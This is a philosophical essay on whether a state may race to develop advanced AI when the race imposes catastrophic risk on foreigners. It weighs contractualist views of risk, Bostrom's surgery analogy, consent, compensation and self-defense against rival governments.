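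### Comparing people's prospects

On the ex ante view, people's complaints depend on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A 1% chance of death gives someone a complaint 1% as strong as one against certain death. The best-known defense of this view is Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). On the rival ex post view, complaints depend on how people fare once the outcome is known.

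Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless the government gives them one of three vaccines. Rüger (2018) uses the example in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* to show where the two views disagree.

| Vaccine | Effect | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralyzing | Every child survives with one paralyzed leg | A paralyzed leg | A paralyzed leg |
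| Risky | Each child has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of dying; the rest stay healthy | A 1 in 1,000 chance of death | Death |
| Selective | 1,000 children whose names are known die; the rest stay healthy | Certain death | Death |

Both views prefer the paralyzing vaccine to the selective one, but they disagree about the risky vaccine. Rüger scores a healthy life at 10, a life with one paralyzed leg at 8 and death at 0. A child's expected score is then 8 with the paralyzing vaccine and 9.99 with the risky one. If the government were choosing for only one child, it would choose the risky vaccine. Frick argues that the same reasoning holds for each of the million children, so the government should choose it for all of them, even though about 1,000 will die. It can tell every family that it did what was best for their child given what it knew.

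Each child faces the same 1 in 1,000 risk as in the AI illustration, but the child gets a healthy leg in return, while a Peruvian farmer may get nothing. On Rüger's scale, the race makes the farmer 0.01 worse off, which is his complaint against it. If the state doesn't race, each of its citizens loses the benefits of racing but avoids the 0.01 loss from the added risk. Her complaint is therefore stronger than the farmer's if those benefits exceed 0.02, for example because racing would lower her chance of dying in a foreign attack by more than 0.2 percentage points.

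A racing state can meet this standard much more easily than one based on total deaths, which would require the United States to lower each American's chance of death by about 2.4 percentage points. The ex ante view ignores how many foreigners are at risk. Refusing to add up complaints protects Jones from a crowd of football fans, but it can also let the interests of a small population with a lot at stake override the objections of billions who each have less at stake.

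Suppose that holding back would delay a new drug and one known patient would die as a result. His complaint against restraint would be about 1,000 times as strong as any foreigner's complaint against racing. If only the strength of complaints mattered, the state could risk everyone's life to save his. A contractualist can answer that the patient is asking for help, while the foreigners are asking the state not to endanger them. Scanlon's theory allows this answer, since he thinks people might be unable to reject a principle that forbids killing one person to save others. But the answer relies on the distinction between harming and failing to help, which the ex ante view does not supply.

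Frick himself thinks the numbers sometimes matter. In another of his examples, a mining company can either rescue Jones, a miner trapped underground, or spend the money on safety and cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future workers. The ex ante view favors rescuing Jones, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 future workers, it would save 20 on average, and Frick concedes that the view "goes too far" if it still favors Jones. He thinks people's general well-being should then count as well. Rüger objects that a theory isn't very informative if its defenders add utilitarian considerations whenever its answer looks wrong. Even so, someone who accepts that 20 expected deaths can outweigh one certain death is unlikely to ignore 8.3 million expected deaths.

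### Victims nobody can name

Another problem for the ex ante view is that losing information can change what it permits. Rüger imagines that the government has tested all the children and knows the selective vaccine will fail to protect exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer failure has destroyed the link between results and names. As far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The ex ante view therefore permits a vaccine that it would have forbidden before the link was lost, even though the same 1,000 children would die either way.

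In another example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but crack and leave the hostages slightly disfigured. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, then under contractualism you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, every hostage has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at the weak box, with an average score of 9.62 instead of 9.52. On the ex ante view, you should then let him kill whoever is inside. Rüger thinks contractualism was supposed to rule out this kind of trade, in which one person dies to spare others a minor injury.

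Steuwer tries to repair the view by separating real chance from ignorance. He discusses cases by Michael Otsuka in which the American government must stop a deadly comet and has two ways to do it. One would make a Florida man, Bob Johnson, lose his leg. The other would release dust over California that would kill the one Californian among 40 million who has a certain gene, and nobody knows who that is. Steuwer thinks this person has a full complaint against death, because the dust would be certain to kill him or her. But if a giant roulette wheel would choose the victim after the government had acted, nobody would be doomed in advance, and Steuwer would let the government spare Bob's leg. Otsuka would protect the Californian in both cases.

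Misuse of AI could produce victims like the person with the gene. Suppose a government approves the early release of a model although it knows that criminals will use it to attack hospitals running one outdated program. Some patients on ventilators will almost certainly die, but nobody has a list of the hospitals. If every patient in the world is treated as facing a tiny risk, no one has much of a complaint. On Steuwer's view, the patients in those hospitals have very strong complaints, and the government can't weaken those complaints by choosing not to identify the patients. Frick would probably object to the release too if the list were easy to compile, because he excuses this kind of ignorance only when getting more information would be too burdensome.

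Loss of control is harder to classify. When a state chooses a method for training an AI system, it may already be settled whether that method will produce a system nobody can control, much as the Californian's genes are settled. But the government in the comet case knows that the dust will kill someone, whereas a state in an AI race doesn't know whether its method dooms everyone or no one.

### Looking back from the outcome

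The ex post view avoids the trouble with names because it asks what the victims could say after the event, whoever they turn out to be. Sophia Reibetanz supports it with an example in which a hundred people are working in a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only one other person can disarm it, and she will catch pneumonia if she does. If she doesn't, one of the workers will suffer an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia. Each worker has only a 1% chance of being injured, so on the ex ante view each has a complaint one-tenth as strong as hers, and she may refuse. Most people think she should disarm the mine. Reibetanz reasons that since somebody is sure to be injured if she doesn't, that person's complaint should count in full.

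Scanlon also took the ex post view in 1998, though he has since moved away from it. In Frick's example, the view would have the government paralyze a million legs. Its main difficulty is that almost everything people do eventually kills someone. Elizabeth Ashford pointed out that if people travel by air, falling wreckage will sooner or later kill someone on the ground, and that death is worse than anything a passenger would suffer by staying at home. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, gives the even more ordinary example of the screens on the backs of airplane seats. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. If making these screens causes a share of that pollution equal to their share of the world economy, they kill between 100 and 330 people a year. Fried concludes that contractualist principles of this kind either are aggregation under another name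 or would forbid all action.

Scanlon replied in 1998 that people may carry on a risky activity if they take reasonable precautions, because a stricter principle would make life too confined. This defends an airline that maintains its planes better than it defends a racing state, which by definition accepts less safety for speed. The state would have to argue that further precautions were unreasonable because they would let its rival win, so it would need to show how bad the rival's victory would be for the people at risk.

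James Lenman draws on both views. The motivation comes from two ambulance cases by Frances Kamm. A city might let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills, since everyone could accept the policy in advance. But it seems wrong for the city to forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian she can see, even if the delay would kill the five patients on board. By analogy, a state might be allowed to accept some background risk from AI, but it would have to stop if its engineers found a specific danger.

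Rahul Kumar adapts Ashford's air travel case to someone who gets nothing from flying. Jeb is an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and lives under a flight path, and a piece of a passing plane kills him. Unlike most people, Jeb had reason to object to air travel before the accident as well as after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that contractualists reply by looking at broader principles. Although Jeb doesn't want air travel, he wants to live in his own way, so he benefits from a rule that lets everyone pursue their goals even if this puts others at a small risk.

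A racing state might say the same to Peru, which also wants to be free to run airlines and build dams. But Scanlon's test applies to principles for everyone's behavior, so a permission for one state must be acceptable as a permission for all. The world can survive every country having an airline, but if all 193 members of the United Nations each imposed a separate 1 in 1,000 risk of killing everyone, the chance of catastrophe would be about 18%. In practice few countries can race, which lowers the danger but also makes the permission useless to Peru.

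### Deaths that come separately or all together

The ex post view starts from the fact that somebody will die, so it gives less guidance when a death isn't certain. Steuwer illustrates this with two more ways of stopping the comet, both of which give each of 40 million Californians a 1 in 40 million chance of dying. In the first, a gun is pointed at each person and the guns fire independently, so the chance that at least one person dies is 63%. In the second, the government releases a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing everyone in California and is otherwise harmless. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, as with the roulette wheel.

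Reibetanz would give the victim's complaint full weight only if a harm is certain. Steuwer finds this cutoff too sharp. If a coin toss will harm one of two people, learning that the coin might land on its edge and harm neither shouldn't change what anyone may do. He thinks defenders of the ex post view should instead discount the complaint of whoever ends up worst off by the chance that this person will be unharmed. The complaint then keeps 63% of its strength in the gun case but only 1 part in 40 million in the gas case, the same as on the ex ante view.

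The same thing happens in the AI illustration. If each of 8.3 billion people faced a separate 1 in 1,000 risk, the number of deaths would almost certainly be within 15,000 of 8.3 million, and millions of people would have complaints nearly as strong as one against certain death. Racing could have a similar result if it caused a long series of small accidents and attacks. But in the illustration everyone dies or nobody does, so there is a 99.9% chance that the added risk kills no one, and even the worst-off person's complaint is only one-thousandth as strong as one against certain death. The ex post view therefore protects foreigners better against many small disasters than against human extinction.

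Victor Tadros defends treating such cases differently. He would choose an option that might kill nobody, one person or two people over an option certain to kill exactly one, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Steuwer answers that a death is just as bad for the person who dies, however many others die.

Some philosophers try to escape these problems by allowing some complaints to add up. The leading version is Alex Voorhoeve's limited aggregation. He counts a smaller complaint only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest complaint on the other side, and then adds up those that count. So sparing ten people from quadriplegia might outweigh saving one life, but sparing any number of people a headache could not. Voorhoeve bases the cutoff on how far people may put themselves first. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so nobody may cite their own headache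 as a reason for others to let the stranger die.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, applies these views to AI in a critique of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. In her example, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research that lowers the chance of a catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from 1 in a million to 5 in 10 million. The research saves 50 lives on average. If the people's risks were independent, Arthur could tell the patients that he expected about 50 more people to die without the research. But the catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or no one, so he is almost certain that the research will save nobody.

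Curran concludes that Arthur must treat the patients on both the ex ante and the ex post view, and that limited aggregation doesn't change this. To show that a tiny risk of death doesn't count against a likely death, she imagines a man who sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road. He should cross, despite a very small chance of being hit. If such a risk doesn't justify his refusing to help, then people who face a similar risk may not use it to take help away from someone who is dying. This holds even if the catastrophe was already likely, because the argument depends on how much Arthur can change the risk.

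Curran's argument could help a racing state, but only under narrow conditions. The added risk in the illustration is 2,000 times as large as the reduction Arthur could buy, and it is much less clear that the man must cross a road with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing him. Arthur also only decides whom to help, whereas a racing state creates a danger. And the patients' claims prevail because they are almost certain to die without help, so a government could use Curran's reasoning only if some of its people would very probably die unless it raced. Citizens who hope for higher incomes, or who fear a war that may never come, have no comparable complaint.

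Francis reaches the opposite conclusion about such cases. He imagines a choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a 1 in 10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers will all die. Saving the New Yorkers would prevent 800 deaths on average. In his second example, the choice is between saving one man, Ted, from certain death and stopping a lottery that will definitely kill 800 of the 8 million New Yorkers. Almost everyone would stop the lottery. Each New Yorker faces the same 1 in 10,000 risk in both examples, and Francis argues that her complaint can't become weaker just because her neighbors would die with her. If the New Yorkers' complaints count against Ted's certain death, they also count against the Texans' certain deaths, and there are enough complaints to outweigh those deaths.

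Curran anticipates a problem for views like this. Suppose a new flight path would save many travelers a lot of time but pass over an island where one person lives. If a tiny risk of death counted as death when deciding which complaints matter, the travelers' time would never count, and the planes could not fly there. Francis avoids this result by treating a small risk of death as serious enough to count against a certain death, but not serious enough to stop lesser interests from counting. The travelers' time then still counts, and there may be enough travelers to outweigh the islander's risk.

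The table shows how each view treats the added 1 in 1,000 risk of death from racing.

| View | Everyone dies or nobody does | Each person's risk is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Each person has a complaint against a 1 in 1,000 risk | The same |
| Ex post, with Steuwer's discounting | The same as ex ante | Millions have complaints against near-certain death |
| Curran's reading of limited aggregation | The complaints may not count if someone on the other side faces near-certain death | Ex post, the expected deaths count |
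| Francis | All the complaints count and add up | The same |

Francis seems right that the farmer has no less to complain about if the race would kill his family and neighbors too. But his view also lets the racing state's citizens add up their gains, including modest ones. The United States could then justify racing if it made Americans better off by as much, in total, as the 8.3 million expected deaths made the world worse off. This is the demanding standard of 2.4 percentage points per American, except that higher incomes could now help meet it. Joe Horton objects that such views strangely let headaches outweigh the death of someone chosen at random but never the death of someone we can name.

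### Whether the risk itself is a wrong

If the race adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe and none follows, the farmer will live as long as he would have otherwise. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that people can have a complaint even then. He compares putting someone at risk to laying traps where she might walk. She may never step in one, but she has fewer safe paths, and so less control over her own life. Someone who lives under a flight path can move away, but the farmer can't move anywhere to avoid an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, so on this account the race takes away all his safe options.

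Kumar's account gives the farmer a complaint that doesn't depend on lost options, so it avoids the objection that he was never going to use those options and doesn't know he has lost them. That objection resembles the dispute over whether power wrongs people if nobody uses it. As *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* summarizes Kumar's account, one person wrongs another by failing to treat her as someone to whom he owes a justification. A government that never asked whether its reasons for racing could satisfy Peruvians would wrong them even if the race ended well. Kumar's account also doesn't call risk itself a harm, which would have the awkward result that people could demand compensation for a great many more acts.

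Justifying a risk beforehand matters more for extinction than for other dangers. People who survive an accident at an industrial plant can sue its owner, and the prospect of paying damages may make the owner careful. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to complain or pay, so the government must be able to justify the risk before imposing it.

### How nationality affects the complaint

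If an AI catastrophe kills a citizen of the racing state and a foreigner, neither death is worse because of the victim's nationality. Nationality matters more to their prospects beforehand. Suppose racing gives each citizen higher income and better protection worth 0.05 on Rüger's scale, and the added risk is a loss of 0.01 for everyone. Each citizen gains 0.04 overall. A foreigner who gets none of the benefits loses 0.01, and would need a fifth of what a citizen gets to break even. The government can tell its citizens what Frick's government tells the parents, that it did what was best for each of them given what it knew, but it can't truthfully say this to the foreigner.

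So only the foreigner has a complaint, even though the citizen bears the same risk. But this alone doesn't make racing wrong. Each citizen loses 0.04 if the state holds back, and each foreigner loses 0.01 if the state races, so a contractualist who compared only the size of losses would let the state race.

However, Scanlon also lets people reject a principle because of how it distributes burdens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that can survive if no more than 10% of people walk on it. A rule that let only one racial group walk on it would insult everyone else, even if they would rather nobody did, themselves included. A foreigner could object in the same way to a principle that lets a state expose the whole world to a danger and keep the gains for its citizens. The government may reply that nationality, unlike race, is often a fair basis for sharing benefits,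 but that doesn't give the foreigner a reason to risk his life to produce those benefits.

The government also can't easily justify racing by saying it owes this to its citizens. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a report on charitable giving, argues that contractualism doesn't require people to favor those they have special ties to over badly-off strangers. If that holds for charity, it is hard to see how special ties could require a government to endanger strangers.

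Foreigners' prospects also differ. A family in Japan may rely on American protection, and a patient anywhere may hope that faster AI development will bring a cure, as in Nick Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If racing improves their prospects overall, they have no complaint on the ex ante view. Scanlon's test considers what people in a given position generally have reason to want, rather than each person's peculiar wishes. A Peruvian farmer who would get neither protection nor a share of the gains has good reason to reject the race, and his reason would be stronger if the state could have made its AI safer but chose to save time.

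## Whether benefits or consent can make the risk acceptable

A Peruvian farmer has a strong objection to an AI race if he shares the danger and gets nothing in return. But advanced AI might cure his heart disease, and if it also slowed aging, he might live far longer than he could otherwise expect. The racing state could then say that it was taking the risk for his benefit as well as that of its own citizens.

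### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) develops this argument in detail. Bostrom compares building advanced AI to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. The operation could kill her at once, but without it she can expect to live only several more months. He thinks everyone alive is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

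His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence works, medicine becomes so good that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

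(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Launching would raise life expectancy whenever the risk x is below about 97%. At a risk of 50%, for example, people could expect to live 700 more years on average instead of 40. Even if successful AI added only 20 years to each life, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 33%.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple model leaves out the option of waiting, so he adds a version in which AI becomes safer over time while people keep dying. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about 8 months when the risk starts at 20%, and after more than 9 years when it starts at 50%.

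He considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Most importantly for foreigners, he sets aside how countries would share the gains, though he notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others.

If the farmer had only a 1% chance of ever receiving the new treatments, and would otherwise live out his remaining 40 years, the highest risk worth taking for him in Bostrom's simple model would fall from 97% to about 25%. If he had no chance of treatment, no risk would be worth taking. The 25% figure is still high because the model treats a 1% chance of 1,360 extra years as equal to 13.6 extra years for certain. Many people would not give up the certain years for that chance, and Bostrom finds that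 the best wait is usually longer if people value each extra year less than the one before.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A patient decides for herself whether to have an operation. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that Bostrom leaves the decision to a planner who ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom answers that the patient presumably has the final say, and that weighing the risks and benefits can inform the choice whoever makes it. This is a reasonable defense, but it means that a state in the AI race can't treat the paper as permission, just as a surgeon can't operate on a patient who refuses, even if she is right that the operation would lengthen his life.

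In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that most people would choose the operation. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question crazy, but he has no survey to support this. Many people do care about what happens after they die, however, and a little of this concern greatly changes Bostrom's results. Another comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adapts Bostrom's model to people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months.

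The model also doesn't distinguish between giving everyone a chance of a long life and giving some people long lives in a way that kills others. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the share of people who would die. One commenter points out that the simple model then gives the same score to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years of life. Most people would be horrified by the second launch. Bostrom replies that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the expected results are the same, and that some egalitarians object to such unequal outcomes.

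His reply is plausible, but a race could have unequal outcomes too. In surgery, the person who might die is also the person who might be cured. The same is true of a race if the only danger is a catastrophe that kills everyone and the cures would reach everyone. But misuse or war could kill some people while others live to benefit. If an attacker used a rushed model to shut down a hospital in Lisbon, and the model was later used to cure heart disease, the patients who died in the shutdown would get nothing from the cure. The state might answer their ex ante complaints by saying that each once had a better chance of being cured than of being killed, but that would be false of a patient who was too ill to live until the cure arrived.

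### What speed is worth to foreigners

An argument for building superintelligence doesn't by itself justify building it before a rival does. The farmer benefits when a treatment reaches him, whichever country developed it. Racing can help him by bringing the treatment sooner, so the time saved has to justify the added risk.

Bostrom's formulas give a rough estimate of how much added risk would cancel the benefit of getting superintelligence sooner. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the state does not race, and racing would bring superintelligence a year earlier, with everyone receiving the treatments at once. The average person would then gain as long as racing added less than about 2 percentage points of risk. However, the formulas assume that 2.5% of people die each year, which Bostrom chose to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The actual 170,000 deaths a day amount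 to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, since most people alive are not old. At that rate, the average person would gain only if racing added less than about 0.6 percentage points of risk.

This still gives racing a serious defense. In the earlier illustration, the added risk of 1 in 1,000 would be worth taking for the average person if racing brought the treatments about two months sooner. But if racing added 6 percentage points of risk, as in one version of the two-team example, it would have to bring the treatments about ten years sooner.

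Racing probably wouldn't save much time. If a rival would have built the same system a month later, winning brings the farmer its benefits at most a month sooner. A racing state also tries to slow its rivals, which delays the benefits of their work. And new medicines usually need long clinical trials, as Bostrom himself points out, so finishing an AI system two months sooner may not bring a drug to Peru two months sooner.

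Some supporters of speed say that delay harms the sick. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic of this view points out that patients can't sue a scientist for retiring a year before finding a cure, but they can sue a factory whose emissions gave them cancer. A supporter of speed replies that a government forcing AI companies to pause is like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. A state that slows its own program is more like the scientist, because foreigners had no claim to its work, while a state that stops other countries' programs is closer to the person with the gun. But anyone would be right to stop the surgeon if the operation might kill everyone else in the hospital.

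Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching AGI quickly and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, since researchers could learn most about its safety by testing the actual system. He likes the idea of a leader using up its lead on such a pause, but adds that fierce competition leaves less room for one. A state that followed this advice even if a rival overtook it would not be racing in the strict sense. Bostrom also warns that a pause could move the work to less careful countries, which is a reason to seek an agreement with rivals before the pause begins.

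### Individual vetoes and tolerable risks

Foreigners' consent might make the risk acceptable even if the benefits don't justify imposing it on them. Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) begins with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to lift. He asks a passenger and her family whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passenger refuses. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people before deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5.

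Doctors need each patient's informed consent, but Häggström doubts that this rule can work for technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project, and technological progress would end. Without a veto, some people would face risks they had never accepted. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks it would then be wrong to speak of informed consent.

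A state might therefore need consent only for risks above a certain level. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept for AI's benefits their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström doesn't give a figure for himself, but he thinks the current risk is far above what he would accept. He notes that even a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, though he hesitates to rely on such calculations when the probability is tiny. According to Roussel and colleagues, median forecasts of human extinction from superintelligence are often around 5%. That is more than Aaronson would accept, but it is the total risk, not the risk that one state adds by racing.

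Aaronson's 2% is also only the risk he would accept for himself. A mountaineer may take a 2% risk of dying on a climb, but he may not impose that risk on a stranger. In Häggström's view, developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, rather than outsiders having to prove that it is large.

Häggström adds that limiting the risk of each release is not enough, because the risks accumulate. If each release had an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of 35 releases would do so would be about 51%. Keeping the total below 2% would mean limiting each release to about 0.06%. The total would grow more slowly if the releases shared the same possible flaw, since a safe release would then be evidence that the next one was safe. Someone who agrees to a 2% risk once has not agreed to it 35 times, so any consent to a race would have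 to cover the total risk from all competitors. Otherwise, each state could stay within the limit by counting only its own releases, even if the total exceeded it.

### Why voters in a racing state can't consent for foreigners

Häggström does not think each individual should have a veto, but he thinks AI companies need the public's collective consent. He would want elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well, and he saw no sign of either in 2025. Such an election might justify exposing a country's own people to the risk, but it could not justify exposing anyone else.

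An election can bind the losing side because its voters had a say, can try to reverse the decision next time, and belong to the society that shares the benefits. None of this is true of a farmer in Peru. Even if every American voted to race, only about 4% of the people at risk would have consented. China's government rules about 17% of the world's population, but it could hardly claim even their consent, because they can't vote it out.

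Suppose the taxi driver asks his passengers whether to jump the gap and they all vote yes, but the car might land on a boat full of people. The vote settles whether he may risk his passengers' lives, but it has no bearing on whether he may risk the lives of the people on the boat. If anything, it makes his conduct look worse, because he evidently thought that people in danger had a right to be asked, yet he didn't ask the people on the boat.

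In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This would give the farmer a vote, but nobody can hold such an election. A world majority could also vote to keep the gains for itself and leave the minority with only the risk. The minority would have much the same complaint as people outside a racing state do now.

### Hypothetical consent and consent by governments

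A racing state can't claim that foreigners would agree to the risk if it avoids asking them because it expects them to refuse. It might say they would agree if they understood what AI could do for them. Doctors use similar reasoning when they operate on an unconscious patient, but they do so because the patient can't answer, waiting could kill him, and the operation is for his benefit. If he wakes up, they have to ask him. People in Peru and other countries can answer now, and the state could at least poll them.

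Asking foreign governments would be more practical. The government with the chemical plant could negotiate with its neighbor, which might agree in return for inspections, cheap fertilizer and the right to shut the plant down in an emergency. Governments already impose some risks on their own citizens, for example by building dams, so Peru's government could plausibly accept a modest risk on Peruvians' behalf if they shared in the benefits. Negotiations would also force the racing state to disclose what it knew about the danger.

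A government's consent on behalf of its people has limits. A dictator may trade his people's safety for weapons or money. A democratic government may sign because it fears losing access to American or Chinese AI, and agreement under such pressure means little. If 150 countries agreed, that would help justify the race to most of the world, but people in the countries that refused would still be in danger without their governments' consent.

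### Sharing the gains and paying for the risk

The racing state could promise to share its gains whether or not other governments consented. In the earlier example, a foreigner would break even if he received a fifth of a citizen's benefit. Sharing would also answer the complaint that his life was put at risk for other people's profit.

But the promise has to be credible. A state that won a decisive strategic advantage could break it, and nobody could enforce it. Access can end quickly even without such an advantage, as it did when Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. The state could make its promise more credible by giving something up before the outcome was known, for example by placing copies of its models and the computers to run them in other countries. A racing state would be reluctant to do this because a rival might steal the models.

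Even a credible promise to share the benefits doesn't replace consent. If a man secretly bets his neighbor's savings on a horse, he wrongs her even if he plans to give her half the winnings. Such a promise also doesn't reduce the danger, whereas someone who buys carbon offsets can at least claim to cancel their pollution.

Compensation after the event can work for smaller disasters. A state could pay into an international fund for the victims of attacks that used its AI, and the money could support the families of those killed. Compensation is impossible if a catastrophe kills everyone, because nobody is left to receive it.

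The state would therefore have to pay people for the risk in advance. Suppose each foreigner would accept $1,000 for an added 1 in 1,000 risk of death. If the United States were the racing state, it would owe about $8 trillion. Poor people might accept less, but only because they need the money more, and some people would refuse any sum. Having to pay would at least give the state a reason to make its AI safer. If it cut the added risk to 1 in 10,000 and the price fell in proportion, it would save more than $7 trillion.

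## Racing in self-defense and harm to bystander nations

Someone who fights off an attacker doesn't need the attacker's consent and doesn't owe him compensation for a broken arm. A racing state may likewise say that it needs no consent and owes no compensation, because it is defending its people against a government that would otherwise dominate them. This answers the attacker's complaint but not that of bystanders, who are most of the people a race endangers.

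### The threat that supporters of racing describe

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the defensive argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares a country that is one to three years behind on superintelligence to Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but its technology was 20 to 30 years older, and it lost at least 20,000 soldiers while the coalition lost 292. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them. A dictator with this power could conquer other countries and rule his own forever, since robot soldiers and police would never rebel.

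In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a similar danger of a global totalitarian dictatorship. He argues that only comparably powerful AI could counter a dictatorship's drones, cyberattacks and propaganda, so he wants a coalition of democracies to lead in AI. He also fears that democratic governments might turn these tools on their own people, so he would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

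Official American documents present the AI race as a matter of both defense and dominance. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance" and promises Americans national security if they win. In a preamble quoted by the Harvard Kennedy School, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. A country can be safe from domination without dominating anyone, so a purely defensive argument supports a smaller goal than dominance.

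China could make the same argument. An official in Beijing could cite the Action Plan, or the 2024 essay, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, in which Amodei called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". Any conditions that self-defense has to meet apply to both countries.

### When defensive harm is permissible

Suppose a gunman in a crowded market starts shooting at Ana, who also has a gun. Most people think she may shoot back because he has become liable to defensive harm, meaning that through his own conduct he has lost the right not to be shot.

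Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable to defensive harm. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that a person may kill a gunman who will otherwise violate her right not to be killed, even if someone has drugged him and he is not at fault. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), requires the attacker to be morally responsible for an unjust threat, though a little responsibility can be enough. He thinks a careful driver is liable if her car suddenly swerves toward a pedestrian, because she chose to drive knowing that cars can kill. Jonathan Quong argues in *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020) that the driver is not liable. In his view, people become liable by acting in ways that would be acceptable only if their victims had no right against the harm, and careful driving is acceptable even though pedestrians have that right.

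Ana's defense must also be necessary. If she could lock herself in a shop and be just as safe, she may not kill the gunman. Her defense must be proportionate too. She may kill him to save her life, but not to stop him from stealing an apple. McMahan calls this last requirement narrow proportionality, because it concerns harm to someone who is liable.

If Ana's bullet might also hit a shopper, her defense must pass a further test, which McMahan calls wide proportionality. The shopper isn't liable and still has a right not to be shot. Ana therefore needs a lesser-evil justification, which lets her override that right only if she would prevent much more harm than she caused. Saving one life by taking another does not meet that standard.

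### The rival's government, its citizens and everyone else

A government doesn't become liable just by building something that could destroy its neighbors. France and Britain have enough nuclear weapons to destroy many cities, but Belgium may not attack their submarines. What a government is likely to do with its power also matters. Aschenbrenner points to China's detention of a million Uyghurs, its suppression of freedom in Hong Kong and its aim of taking Taiwan. But he also writes that he does not know the Chinese government's intentions, and that it might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence.

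A government can also be liable for what it is already doing. If it accepts less safety to move faster, it endangers foreigners now, whatever it plans to do with its AI later. Any racing state is open to this charge, including one that says it is racing in self-defense.

Narrow proportionality rarely rules out racing against a liable government, because losing the race mainly deprives that government of a chance to dominate others, which it had no right to. It would have a legitimate complaint if the winner went on to dominate it permanently, just as a burglar would if the person who disarmed him then held him captive for life.

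The rival's citizens are in a different position. Amodei says that Chinese people have no voice in their government's actions and are the ones most likely to suffer from its use of AI. If so, few of them are responsible for any threat their government poses. Helen Frowe argues in *Defensive Killing* (2014) that civilians who contribute to an unjust war can be liable too, if they had a reasonable chance not to. Her reasoning might apply to engineers who knowingly build AI for conquest, but not to a nurse in Chengdu or any child. In the earlier 1-in-1,000 illustration, about 1.4 million of the expected deaths would be in China, and nearly all of these people belong in the same moral category as the shopper in the market.

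| | Rival government | Most of the rival's citizens | Bystander nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Yes, if it poses an unjust threat | No | No |
| Necessity | The state must choose less harmful means that work as well | The state should also accept some cost to spare them | The same as for the rival's citizens |
| Proportionality | Narrow | Wide | Wide |
| Justification for serious harm | Self-defense | Lesser evil | Lesser evil |

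### Less dangerous ways to be safe

Katzke and Futerman think states have a safer alternative to racing, which is a verified agreement that none of them will build superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and they say inspections have historically worked under these conditions. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty fanciful because, in a close race, a country that broke it could gain a decisive lead within months, and each side would fear that the other was about to break it. He adds that countries have struggled even with climate treaties, which he thinks are much easier.

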